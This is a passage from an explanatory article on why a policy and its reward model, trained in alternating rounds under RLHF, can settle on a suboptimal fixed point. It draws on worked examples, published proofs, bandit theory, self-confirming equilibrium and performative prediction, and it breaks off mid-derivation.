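# Premature convergence when a policy and its reward model are trained in turns

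## How do a policy and a reward model train each other?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. It involves two models. The policy is the model being trained to answer or act; mathematically, it is a probability distribution over outputs. The reward model is a second network that learns from people's judgements to score any output. Its score stands in for the true reward, which is whatever the people judging actually want. Asking people for every reward would be impractical, because reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of trial and error. Using a reward model, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents'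 interactions with their environments.

The policy learns from the reward model's scores, and the reward model learns from people's judgements of the policy's outputs. If those outputs are narrow or poor, the reward model has little to learn from, and the two can settle on behaviour worse than the policy could have learned. This premature convergence is hard to notice from training measures alone, because the policy scores well and the reward model's predictions match people's judgements.

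### One round, step by step

Work on a language model usually starts after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers. A frozen copy of that model serves later as the reference policy. Then:

1. The policy generates two or more outputs for each prompt in a batch.
2. Labellers, who may be people or other AI models, mark which output they prefer.
3. The developers fit the reward model to these preferences.
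4. The developers train the policy, by reinforcement learning, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

The new policy generates the next batch and the cycle starts over. One pass through it is a round.

Christiano and colleagues ran all of this at once, with contractors comparing video clips one or two seconds long while the agent kept training and the reward model kept updating on their answers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models and had trouble with the continuous version. A bug in any one part broke the whole run, and bad labellers were sometimes discovered only after their labels had gone into the reward model. They recommended working in batches instead: labelling some outputs, fitting the reward model, freezing it, training the policy, then labelling outputs from the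 new policy. Later work, such as *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), repeated the cycle many times. By 2026, state-of-the-art pipelines had generally shifted to this iterative form, according to *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan).

The batched version has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the policy trains against a fixed reward model. This needs no new human labels, so the loop can be long. Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on two million samples with at most 60,000 human labels. The outer loop repeats the cycle of generating, labelling, refitting and retraining. Gauthier and colleagues treat training the two models as two linked optimisation problems, where solving either one changes the other. The reward model's parameters minimise an error averaged over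 the current policy's outputs, while the policy's parameters maximise a score that depends on the reward model's parameters.

The labelled outputs can come from sources other than the current policy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed labellers summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, several baseline systems and the human writers of the original dataset. Data from the policy being trained is called on-policy, and all other data is off-policy. The mixture determines the coverage of the labels, which is the extent to which they include the outputs that a good policy would produce.

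### From preferences to scores

A preference says only that one output beat another. To turn preferences into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of output y for prompt x, the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x, y₁)) shows that the probability depends only on the difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the result. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until these predicted probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

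The reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone changes neither the predicted preferences nor the policy that is best under the reward. Developers therefore choose the zero point by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, rescaled their scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's outputs.

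That freedom is harmless, but the dependence on differences also means that the labels carry no information about features shared by both outputs in every pair, which matters more for the loop. If both outputs always open with the same stock phrase, for example, the phrase adds the same amount to both scores and cancels out, so the labels can't show whether it is any good. The labels also carry no information about a kind of output that never appears in a comparison. The reward model will still give it a score, but that score is extrapolated from other outputs, and no label has tested it.

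### From scores to a policy

Training the policy on the score alone tends to end in gibberish that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. With π for the policy and π_ref for the reference policy, the inner loop maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over outputs that the policy itself produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The number β sets how large the penalty is for a given departure from π_ref. Ziegler and colleagues say the penalty is meant to keep some randomness in the policy, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and, in their writing tasks, to keep the text coherent.

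This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The best policy, then, is the reference policy reweighted, with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential of its score. The reweighting can be severe. For news summaries Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1, and at that value a one-point lead multiplies the odds of one output over another by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. No output that the reference policy could produce ever reaches a probability of exactly zero. It can easily become so rare, though, that a batch of a few thousand samples will not contain it, and then no labeller sees it.

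The choice of reference policy in the penalty also matters. If it stays the same in every round, the ideal policy depends only on the latest reward model, and a corrected score can immediately restore a suppressed output. Gauthier and colleagues note that practical iterative methods may instead penalise distance from the previous round's policy. After several rounds, the policy is then proportional to the original reference policy times exp(S/β), where S is the sum of the scores from all rounds. If an output was underrated in three rounds, later scores have to make up for all three.

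### Why repeat the rounds at all?

A single round would be cheaper, but the reward model would learn only from the outputs of an early, mediocre policy, which step 4 then changes. Ziegler and colleagues say they collected labels throughout training because the further the policy moves from where it started, the less its outputs resemble those the reward model learned from. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) adds that early outputs mostly deserve low rewards, so the reward model is least reliable on the good outputs that a better policy has to tell apart.

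Ziegler and colleagues trained one summarising model with labels collected as the policy improved and another with the same number of labels, all on the original model's outputs. Human judges preferred the first model's summaries for 64% of Reddit posts in the results table (the paper's introduction gives 71%) and 65% of news articles. Collecting labels during training made almost no difference on simpler tasks, which involved continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. These comparisons are between single training runs, and the researchers warned that the corresponding gap on an automatic measure of summary quality might be largely noise. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reported that correcting the reward model for the policy's drift gave higher win rates than a standard pipeline, in both summarisation and chat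 and with two families of language model. This indirectly supports the idea that reward models become less accurate as the policy changes.

Evidence from industrial practice for the need for on-policy data is limited. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, Lambert describes on-policy data as an important working assumption of the field but acknowledges that the need for it "is not well documented". He cites developers' reports of gains over several stages of training. He also uses "on-policy" loosely, to mean data from the current family of models, not strictly from the latest version.

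### Two ways of getting stuck

Reinforcement learning can stall even with a perfect reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, call the resulting shortfall the reward-result gap and list ordinary causes for it, such as rewards that come too rarely, badly chosen training settings and too little exploration. Ziegler and colleagues observed such a shortfall directly in one experiment by replacing the human labellers with a known scoring function and using the formula above to estimate the best achievable policy. After two million samples, their trained policy was still well short of that estimate, but more training closed most of the gap.

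This kind of local optimum occurs in the inner loop, where the reward is fixed. A better policy for that reward exists, but training has not found it. Longer training, a fresh start or a better algorithm may help.

The outer loop can reach a fixed point even when every component works as intended. Suppose the inner loop finds the exact optimum for the reward model it is given, and the reward model agrees with the labellers on every pair they have seen. In the next round, the policy produces the same kinds of output, the labellers give the same verdicts, the reward model learns the same scores, and the inner loop returns the same policy. The best policy paired with an accurate reward model is a fixed point, but so is a worse policy whose reward model underrates something the policy no longer produces. More inner-loop training cannot change the second pair, because the policy is already optimal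 for the scores it receives, but showing the labellers a different set of outputs could.

### Where the worry was stated

Leike and colleagues identified part of the problem in 2018. They wrote that a reward model should be accurate on situations the agent has never visited, partly to steer the agent away from bad ones and towards good ones. A reward model that learns only from the agent's own behaviour is not guaranteed to do either.

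Two years later, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the general phenomenon, in which an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. Their main example was content recommendation. A news service that promotes inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, and its predictions then look better because the remaining readers are easier to predict. In their simulated service, the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps, though the drift was built into the simulation. They did not consider such shifts inherently bad, since a working collision alarm also changes its own data by preventing crashes. They also distinguished a change in who the users are from a change in what those users like. Joint training of a policy and a reward model needs only the first kind, since the mix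 of outputs shifts even if the labellers' tastes stay the same.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to RLHF in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They wrote that features the reward model overrates gradually become more common in the feedback data, and features it underrates disappear from it. Errors can then accumulate, and they become difficult to correct "once the policy stops generating diverse alternatives".

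At first, underrating a feature is more dangerous than overrating it. The policy produces an overrated feature more often, so labellers see plenty of it and can mark it down as long as some outputs lack it. An underrated feature becomes scarce, so labellers never provide the labels that would correct the error. This difference fades once the policy has narrowed. When every output has the overrated feature, both sides of every comparison contain it and its effect cancels, as with the stock phrase, so labellers can no longer correct that error either.

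Casper and colleagues sorted the problems of RLHF into fundamental ones, which would take a different method to overcome, and tractable ones, which better technique within RLHF could address. They classed this problem as tractable, and their reason, given in one sentence of an appendix, is that synchronous learning "or other strategies" can mitigate it. Synchronous learning updates both models together, which keeps the reward model current with the policy. But it does not bring back outputs that the policy has stopped producing, so the case for calling the problem tractable depends mostly on the other strategies.

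### How often to collect fresh labels

Training the reward model only once, on a fixed collection of labelled outputs, breaks the loop but brings the opposite risk of overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the true reward falls. Casper and colleagues warn that a reward model trained only on such offline data is likely to misgeneralise, assigning wrong scores to outputs unlike those in the collection. If those wrong scores are high, the policy will move towards those outputs.

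Developers must choose how long to train the policy before collecting new labels. Casper and colleagues argue that if the interval is too short, training does not make full use of the labels developers already have, and if it is too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable. It is hard to tell during a run which is happening, because that would take labelled outputs from the region the policy is just entering. Casper and colleagues suggest two cheaper warning signs, the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy and disagreement among several reward models trained side by side.

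Commercial labelling schedules also make it hard to postpone a batch until the policy is ready. Lambert describes a typical contract as weekly deliveries over about six weeks, with labellers for subjects such as mathematics or programming booked weeks ahead. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and developers hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Teams new to the process sometimes see no improvement, he writes, and have to keep buying labels for the outputs of models they have little confidence in.

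## How can the loop settle on a policy that is not the best?

The smallest case in which the loop gets stuck has one prompt and two possible responses, A and B. The true reward is 1 for A and 2 for B, and the reference policy produces each half the time.

Suppose the developers fit the first reward model to only a few labels, and it scores A at 1 and B at 0.2. Chance alone can cause this mistake. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller prefers A to B 27% of the time even though B is a full point better. In three comparisons, A wins at least two about 18% of the time. If A wins exactly two, the best-fitting gap is 0.69 points in its favour, close to the 0.8 assumed here.

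The inner loop now works perfectly. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.8/0.1), or about 2,981, so the probability of B falls to about 1 in 3,000. The average score from the reward model, which is the only measure the developers have, rises from 0.6 to almost 1. But the average true reward falls from 1.5 to almost 1, so the policy is now worse than the model it started from.

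In the next round the policy generates 1,000 pairs. A pair is useful only if it compares A with B. The chance of that is about 2 in 3,000, so a round yields 0.67 useful comparisons on average, and about half of all rounds yield none. In the other pairs both responses are A, so the labeller can only choose at random. Any reward model gives the two responses equal scores and predicts 50%, so these labels fit every reward model equally well. Refitting on these labels leaves the gap at 0.8, and the inner loop returns the same policy.

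The result depends heavily on β:

| β | Chance of B | Useful comparisons per 1,000 pairs | Rounds per useful comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 6 | 280 | less than 1 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 56 | 35 | less than 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 in 8.9 million | 0.0002 | 4,400 |

Halving β squares the odds of A over B. At β = 0.1 the loop loses a round or two, but at β = 0.05 it needs about 4.4 million labelled pairs to get one useful comparison, so it is effectively stuck. Neither policy would be a fixed point if labels were unlimited, because B's probability is never zero and enough pairs would reveal its value. With a limited labelling budget, the loop stays where it is until it happens to sample B.

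Even then, the loop may not escape. Suppose the developers have kept three original labels, two won by A and one by B. B wins the new comparison 73% of the time, which ties the count at two each, makes the fitted scores equal and returns the next policy to an even split. If A wins instead, it leads three to one, the fitted gap grows to 1.1, and at β = 0.1 the average wait for another useful comparison becomes about 30 rounds.

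### Is A overrated or B underrated?

Labellers could instead give each response a numerical score, and the developers could fit the reward model to those scores. Two different mistakes would then lead to the same bad policy, because each puts A 0.8 ahead of B. The reward model could underrate B, scoring A at 1 and B at 0.2, or overrate A, scoring A at 2.8 and B at 2.

Training corrects the overestimate of A. The policy keeps producing A, labellers keep scoring it 1, and the reward model's score for A drops from 2.8 towards 1. Once that score falls below B's score of 2, the policy switches to B. The underestimate of B persists because the reward model's score for A already matches the labellers' score of 1, and the data contains no information about B.

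Comparisons remove this difference, because both reward models make the same predictions about every pair. Both have the gap between A and B wrong by 1.8 points, and only comparing the two can correct it, so the overestimate persists too.

### Where the second response comes from

In this example, the developers can easily fix the problem by drawing one response in each pair from the trained policy and the other from the original reference policy. About 500 of the 1,000 pairs then compare A with B, and B wins about 365 of them. That is enough to bring the fitted gap close to its true value of one point in B's favour, so the next policy produces B almost every time. The labellers do no more work than before. The fix relies on the example's assumption that the reference policy often produces B.

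A moving reference, reset to the latest policy after each round, makes B even rarer. If the scores stay the same, the second round multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁸ again, bringing them to e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million to one. Two rounds with a moving reference at β = 0.1 therefore leave B as rare as one round at β = 0.05.

Recovery also takes longer with a moving reference. A corrected reward model that scores B one point higher multiplies the odds in B's favour by e¹⁰ per round. With a fixed reference, one such round raises B's probability to nearly 100%. With a moving reference, after two bad rounds, one corrected round raises it to only about 1 in 400, and B becomes the more likely choice in the next round.

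### A proof that the wait can be exponentially long

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO, a loop of this kind without a separate reward model, can stay worse than the best policy for a very long time.

DPO, short for direct preference optimisation, starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

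r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. Any policy therefore implies a gap in reward between any two responses, and developers can fit the policy to the labels directly. For each labelled pair they minimise

−log σ( β log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the function that turns a gap into a Bradley-Terry probability. In the online version, the current policy draws two responses, a labeller picks one, the pair joins all the earlier pairs, and the developers refit the policy to the whole collection. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration, since new kinds of response turn up only through the policy's own randomness.

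Their Proposition 2.1 holds for any β below (log 2)/8, about 0.087. For each such β, there is a two-action problem and a reference policy for which every policy online DPO produces in the first ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds can be at least 1/8 below the best one, after subtracting the KL penalty. The probability of this does not shrink as β falls.

The construction is close to the A and B example. The better action has reward 1 and the worse has reward ½. The reference policy gives the better action only a small probability ε = exp(−c/β), where c is a constant no larger than 1/8. The argument then runs as follows:

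1. Online DPO starts at the reference policy. Both responses in a pair are the worse action with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
2. In such a pair the winner and the loser are the same action, so the two logarithms cancel and the loss is log 2 for every policy. The reference policy minimises it as well as any other.
3. The policy stays where it is, and the next round starts from the same place. The chance that this goes on for 1/(2ε) rounds is roughly 1/e, or 37%.
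4. The better action was worth finding all along. Always choosing it would raise the average reward by almost ½ and cost β log(1/ε) in penalty, which equals c and so is at most 1/8.

Step 2 involves a tie between the only two policies the construction allows, the reference and the best one. An algorithm that broke the tie in favor of the best policy would reach it by luck. But it is reasonable to assume that the policy stays at the reference, because in practice developers adjust a policy by following the slope of the loss, and that slope is zero when the two responses in a pair are identical.

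The assumption about the reference policy matters more. In the proof, ε shrinks with β, so a smaller β comes with a less helpful reference policy. The better action first appears after on the order of 1/ε draws, whatever β is. The value of β determines how rare a response can be before the penalty for moving to it outweighs the gain. When β is small, even very rare responses are worth moving to, but passive sampling takes exponentially long to find them.

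Each round in the proposition has a single pair, so the bound covers only about 6 pairs at β = 0.05. At β = 0.01 it covers about 134,000 pairs, or 134 rounds of 1,000 pairs. Xie and colleagues used a β of 0.1 in their language-model experiments, which is outside the proposition's range. The result rules out a general guarantee for passive exploration when β is small, but it gives little reason to expect a long stall at ordinary settings.

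In the proof, the better response is rare from the start, whereas in the A and B example the reference policy produces it half the time and a bad reward model makes it rare. Xie and colleagues state, without proof, that drawing both responses from the current policy can also fail in this second way when β is small. Their algorithm, XPO, therefore draws one response from the reference policy. It also adds an exploration bonus.

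Better sampling may not help if the model cannot represent the ideal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example of this in which online DPO has a single fixed point, the reference policy, even with a specially designed sampling scheme called PILAF. In the same example, reinforcement learning on the reward finds a better policy among those the model can represent.

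### Sellers who stop learning

Economists had met the same difficulty decades earlier in bandit problems. In these problems, someone chooses repeatedly among options, called arms, whose average payoffs are unknown, and sees only the payoff of the option chosen. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) treats a shopkeeper's choice of price this way, since the shopkeeper can learn how demand depends on price only by charging different prices.

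*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes Rothschild's result that a seller who follows the best possible strategy is not, in general, certain to learn the true demand eventually. The result doesn't depend on the seller being careless, because the best strategy already takes the value of information into account. But the seller also values income now above income later, so testing another price can eventually cost more than the seller expects to gain from it. The seller then stops learning, possibly with a wrong estimate of demand. By contrast, the inner loop of ordinary RLHF maximises the current score without counting the value of what labellers would reveal about an output.

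Harrison and colleagues studied similarly short-sighted sellers. Their seller knows that one of two demand curves is correct and always charges the price that looks best for the next sale. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price p is 1.4 − 0.9p under one curve and 0.8 − 0.3p under the other. The curves cross at a price of 1, where the chance is 50% under both. A seller who thinks the second curve is twice as likely as the first will charge 1. Whether a customer buys at that price gives no evidence for one curve over the other, so the seller's estimate and price never change. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so the seller permanently loses 6% to 8% of the achievable revenue.

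A comparison of A with A is uninformative in the same way, because every reward model predicts 50%. Harrison and colleagues also proved that a seller who keeps a minimum distance from uninformative prices identifies the right curve exponentially fast. The difficulty comes from which observations the seller makes, so a better estimation method would not remove it.

### When does greedy choice fail?

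A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the highest estimated reward. In the textbook example of how this fails, there are two options, and each gives a reward of 0 or 1. The algorithm tries each once and happens to get 0 from the better option and 1 from the worse one. The worse option's average then stays above the better option's estimate of 0, so the algorithm never tries the better option again.

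In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when this can happen for any finite set of possible reward functions. The condition depends on what they call a decoy, a false reward function whose highest-scoring arm is not really the best but has the correct score. In the running example, scores of 1 for A and 0.2 for B are a decoy for the true rewards of 1 and 2, because A scores highest and its true reward is 1. Scores of 2.8 and 2 are not a decoy, because anyone who keeps choosing A will discover that its reward is not 2.8.

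Slivkins and colleagues proved that if a decoy is among the possibilities, a greedy algorithm that starts with one sample of each arm has some chance of settling permanently on the arm that is best under the decoy. For this to happen, the first samples of the other arms must match the decoy's predictions, and the running average of the chosen arm must then stay close to its true value. The chance may be very small, and their lower bound for it falls exponentially with the number of arms. If there is no decoy, the total loss grows only logarithmically with time.

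Their theorem for the basic bandit assumes numerical payoffs. When the data are comparisons drawn from a collapsed policy, the second half of the definition of a decoy no longer applies, because nobody observes A's payoff. Any reward model that puts A far enough ahead can then serve as a decoy, including the one with scores of 2.8 and 2.

Knowledge of how rewards are related can rule out decoys. If the seller or developer knew that the rewards of A and B add up to 3, then after observing a reward of 1 from A, they would know that B's reward is 2 without trying it. Reward models have something like this knowledge because they generalise from one response to another. From labels on other prompts, a reward model may learn that responses like B are good.

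How much this helps depends on the structure. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy choice fails on almost all problems where the payoff is a linear function of an arm's features, or is only known to vary smoothly between similar arms. When the situation changed from one choice to the next, as prompts do, greedy choice succeeded for linear payoffs if the situations were diverse enough, but it still almost always failed when only smoothness was known. A wide range of prompts may therefore protect the loop, but only if what the reward model learns on one prompt is correct on others. The comparison is also inexact because a greedy algorithm drops an arm completely, while a policy with a KL penalty still produces B occasionally, so the loop gets stuck for a very long time rather than forever.

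### Self-confirming equilibrium

In game theory, a resting point of this sort is called a self-confirming equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best reply to what the others do, and everyone is right about what the others would do in every situation. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-confirming equilibrium*, relaxed the second condition so that players need to be right only about situations that actually arise. They may be wrong about the rest, because nothing they see contradicts them. Fudenberg and Levine thought of equilibrium as the result of learning from past play, and pointed to Rothschild's bandit as a reason to expect that learning could end at such a point.

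The policy that produces only A, paired with a reward model that underrates B, closely fits the definition, because the reward model is wrong only about B, which the policy never produces.

*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) uses two invented economies to show why some errors last longer than others. In one, a dictator normally taxes a peasant's harvest lightly and takes all of it only in wartime. An econometrician notices that revenue is higher in the high-tax years and recommends high taxes every year. When the dictator tries this, the peasant stops planting and revenue falls to zero, which is evidence that the recommendation was wrong.

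In the other economy, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one of them refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. In the data, refusing therefore brings a welfare of 0, against an average of 3.3 for granting. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay and welfare would be 4 in each, but the two never refuse together. The evidence on the untried policy is misleading as well as scarce, because it comes from unrepresentative cases. A reward model could be misled similarly if the few examples of B that labellers saw were clumsy ones from an early policy.

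Fudenberg and Levine concluded that excessive pessimism can last indefinitely when decision-makers are impatient, and that it then does more harm than excessive optimism. Patient decision-makers experiment enough to discover that they were too pessimistic, and for them a bad policy adopted through optimism can do more harm. Fudenberg and Levine also noted that an agency that knew the investor's payoffs could work out that the investor would stay, so good enough background knowledge removes this equilibrium without any experiment. This is the same solution as knowing that two rewards add up to 3.

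### Scores that are right but too close together

A policy can stop improving without being in this trap. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that training can stall even when the reward model ranks every pair of outputs correctly. In their account, progress depends on the reward variance, which is the spread of the reward model's scores over the outputs that the policy is likely to produce for a prompt.

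Suppose a reward model scores A at 1.00 and B at 1.01. Its accuracy is perfect because it always ranks B first. Under the reference policy, the variance of its scores is 0.000025, compared with 0.25 for the true rewards. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that score above the policy's average. Both scores here are close to that average, so each step is tiny.

Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. In this example the variance is 10,000 times smaller, which makes the lower bound about 20 times as large. To rule out training that starts slowly and then speeds up, the proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the slope, so the objective is nearly flat for some distance around the starting point.

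A second theorem concerns a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each output. For this policy, a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower at raising the true reward than one that ranks at most a fraction 2/N of all pairs correctly, where N is the number of possible outputs. That fraction is the share of pairs that involve one particular output. A reward model can therefore place one good output correctly above the rest, misrank everything else, and still raise the true reward faster for a while than a perfectly accurate one. In experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a proxy with higher variance sometimes worked better than training on the true reward.

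Developers often rescale scores, which removes the problem when there are only two responses but may not when there are many prompts. If scores differ mostly between easy and hard prompts, they can have an overall variance of 1 and still barely separate the responses to any single prompt. The KL penalty adds to the difficulty. With β at 0.1 and a score gap of 0.01, even the exact optimum gives B a probability of only 52.5%.

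The remedy depends on the kind of plateau. If the reward model correctly ranks B above A but gives them similar scores, rescaling the scores or training for longer can help, and no new labels are needed. If it underrates B and ranks A first, neither helps until labellers compare A with B. Testing the reward model on pairs that contain both responses would show which case applies.

Both problems can occur in succession. Razin and colleagues stress that the same reward model can induce high variance for one policy and low variance for another. Suppose the labels put B a full point ahead only after the policy has collapsed onto A at β = 0.1. Under that policy, the corrected scores have a variance of about 0.0003, roughly 750 times less than under the reference policy. If the developers continue training from the collapsed policy, progress is slow at first because the objective is nearly flat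 there, even though the reward model is now right. Restarting the inner loop from the reference policy avoids this delay.

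## Can retraining the reward model make its errors worse?

In the A and B example, retraining left an error in place because no label contradicted it. Retraining can also create errors, because fitting the reward model to the policy's latest outputs may change the scores it gives other outputs.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of "performative" predictions, which alter the data the model later trains on. In one example, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

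### Stable points and optimal points

Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that result from using that model. A model θ is performatively stable if, for every other model θ′,

error of θ on D(θ) ≤ error of θ′ on D(θ).

It is performatively optimal if, for every θ′,

error of θ on D(θ) ≤ error of θ′ on D(θ′).

A stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data that the stable model produces, so retraining it returns the same model. An optimal model does at least as well as any other when each model is tested on the data that it would itself produce.

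Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises that rate by 0.2 points. A forecaster who starts at 50% and always forecasts the last observed rate moves to 70%, then 74%, then 74.8%. The forecasts converge to 75%, where they match the coin's actual rate. But a forecast of 83% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188. That forecast is too high, since the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, but its error is lower because the coin has become easier to predict.

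*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies these definitions to the loop, taking the reward model as the model and the outputs of a policy trained against it as the data. As the paper points out, a stable reward model performs optimally on those outputs. But the policy can still be bad, because both definitions measure only how well the reward model predicts labels. For example, the reward model that underrates B, fitted to numerical scores for A alone, is stable and even optimal, since its error on A is zero.

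### When does repeated retraining converge?

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- Similar models produce similar data. If two models' parameters differ by some amount, their data distributions differ by at most s times that amount.
- The error is smooth. Its slope changes at most L times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The error is strongly convex in the parameters. It curves upwards by at least m everywhere, like the inside of a bowl, and so has one minimum.

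If s is less than m/L, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most sL/m. With a factor of one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail to converge. In one example, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Most later convergence proofs keep a version of the first condition, according to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026).

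Iterated RLHF tends to violate that condition. Wolf and colleagues note that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy. They used a KL penalty with a β of 0.0001. With that β in the A and B example, changing the score gap by 0.001 points can move the ideal policy's probability of A from under 1% to over 99%. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that training on a misspecified reward can make the policy jump discontinuously. Comparisons of A with A also weaken strong convexity, because they leave the error unchanged when the score gap between A and B changes.

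Failing these conditions removes the guarantee but does not mean that the loop will diverge, and Wolf and colleagues' reward models improved over four rounds. The conditions also affect how good a stable point is. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, when the error does not change too fast with the data, every stable point lies within a distance proportional to s/m of every optimal one. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers often settle for a stable point because ordinary retraining can find one. A stable point is a reasonable substitute for an optimal one when s is small and m is large, which is not the case for a narrow policy with a small β.

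### Policies that change their own rewards

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to policies whose behavior affects their rewards and environment. A policy is stable if it is the best one under the rewards it has brought about, and optimal if it earns the most after the rewards have responded to it.

Their smallest example has two actions. If the policy chooses the first with probability θ, that action pays 0.5 − εθ and the other pays 0.5 + εθ. With ε = 0.2, always choosing the second action is stable and pays 0.5. Choosing the first action a quarter of the time pays 0.525 on average, because it raises the second action's payoff to 0.55. But a learner that treats the current payoffs as fixed drops the first action because it pays only 0.45, and the average falls back to 0.5. In RLHF, an output with a low score can similarly be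 worth producing for its effect on the next reward model.

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if a penalty on concentrated behaviour is large enough. When there is one state and only the rewards change in response to the policy, their proof requires a penalty 24 times the sensitivity of the rewards if only the immediate reward counts, and 240,000 times at a discount factor of 0.9. With finite data, they also need an assumption about how much of the possible behaviour the data covers, because the learner observes new rewards only for what its current policy does. Mandal and Radanović (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process*, need a similar coverage condition in a model meant for larger problems. A policy that has narrowed to one kind of output is likely to violate this condition.

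All of these guarantees concern stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes every earlier method in the field as pursuing a stable but suboptimal policy, and aims to find an algorithm that reaches the optimal one.

### The policy as leader

Gauthier and colleagues ask how RLHF would change if policy training accounted for the next reward model. A small example shows why this might help.

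Suppose a policy can write one-page summaries, which have a true reward of 1, or two-page summaries, which have a true reward of 0.9. A crude reward model scores each summary as w times its number of pages. The developers fit w to labellers' numerical scores for the latest outputs, and they use no KL penalty.

1. The policy starts with one-page summaries, so w is 1. The reward model scores one page correctly but gives two pages a score of 2.
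2. The inner loop moves the policy to two pages.
3. Labellers give the new summaries 0.9, so w falls to 0.45.
4. The reward model now scores two pages correctly at 0.9, but it scores one page at only 0.45. The policy stays at two pages.

Retraining has corrected one error but created another, which keeps the policy where it is. Always writing two pages is stable even though it is worse than always writing one page, which is optimal but unstable.

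In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move and the other responds. Gauthier and colleagues treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower, which approximates practice if developers train the reward model nearly to convergence between policy updates. Let θ now be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and J(θ, φ) the average score minus the KL penalty. If φ*(θ) is the reward model refitted to the policy's outputs, the leader maximises

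F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)).

In the example, F is 1 for one page and 0.9 for two, so the leader should write one page. Ordinary training compares the policies under the current reward model, which gives 1 for one page and 2 for two, so it leads to two pages.

### The term that ordinary training leaves out

By the chain rule, the gradient of F has two parts:

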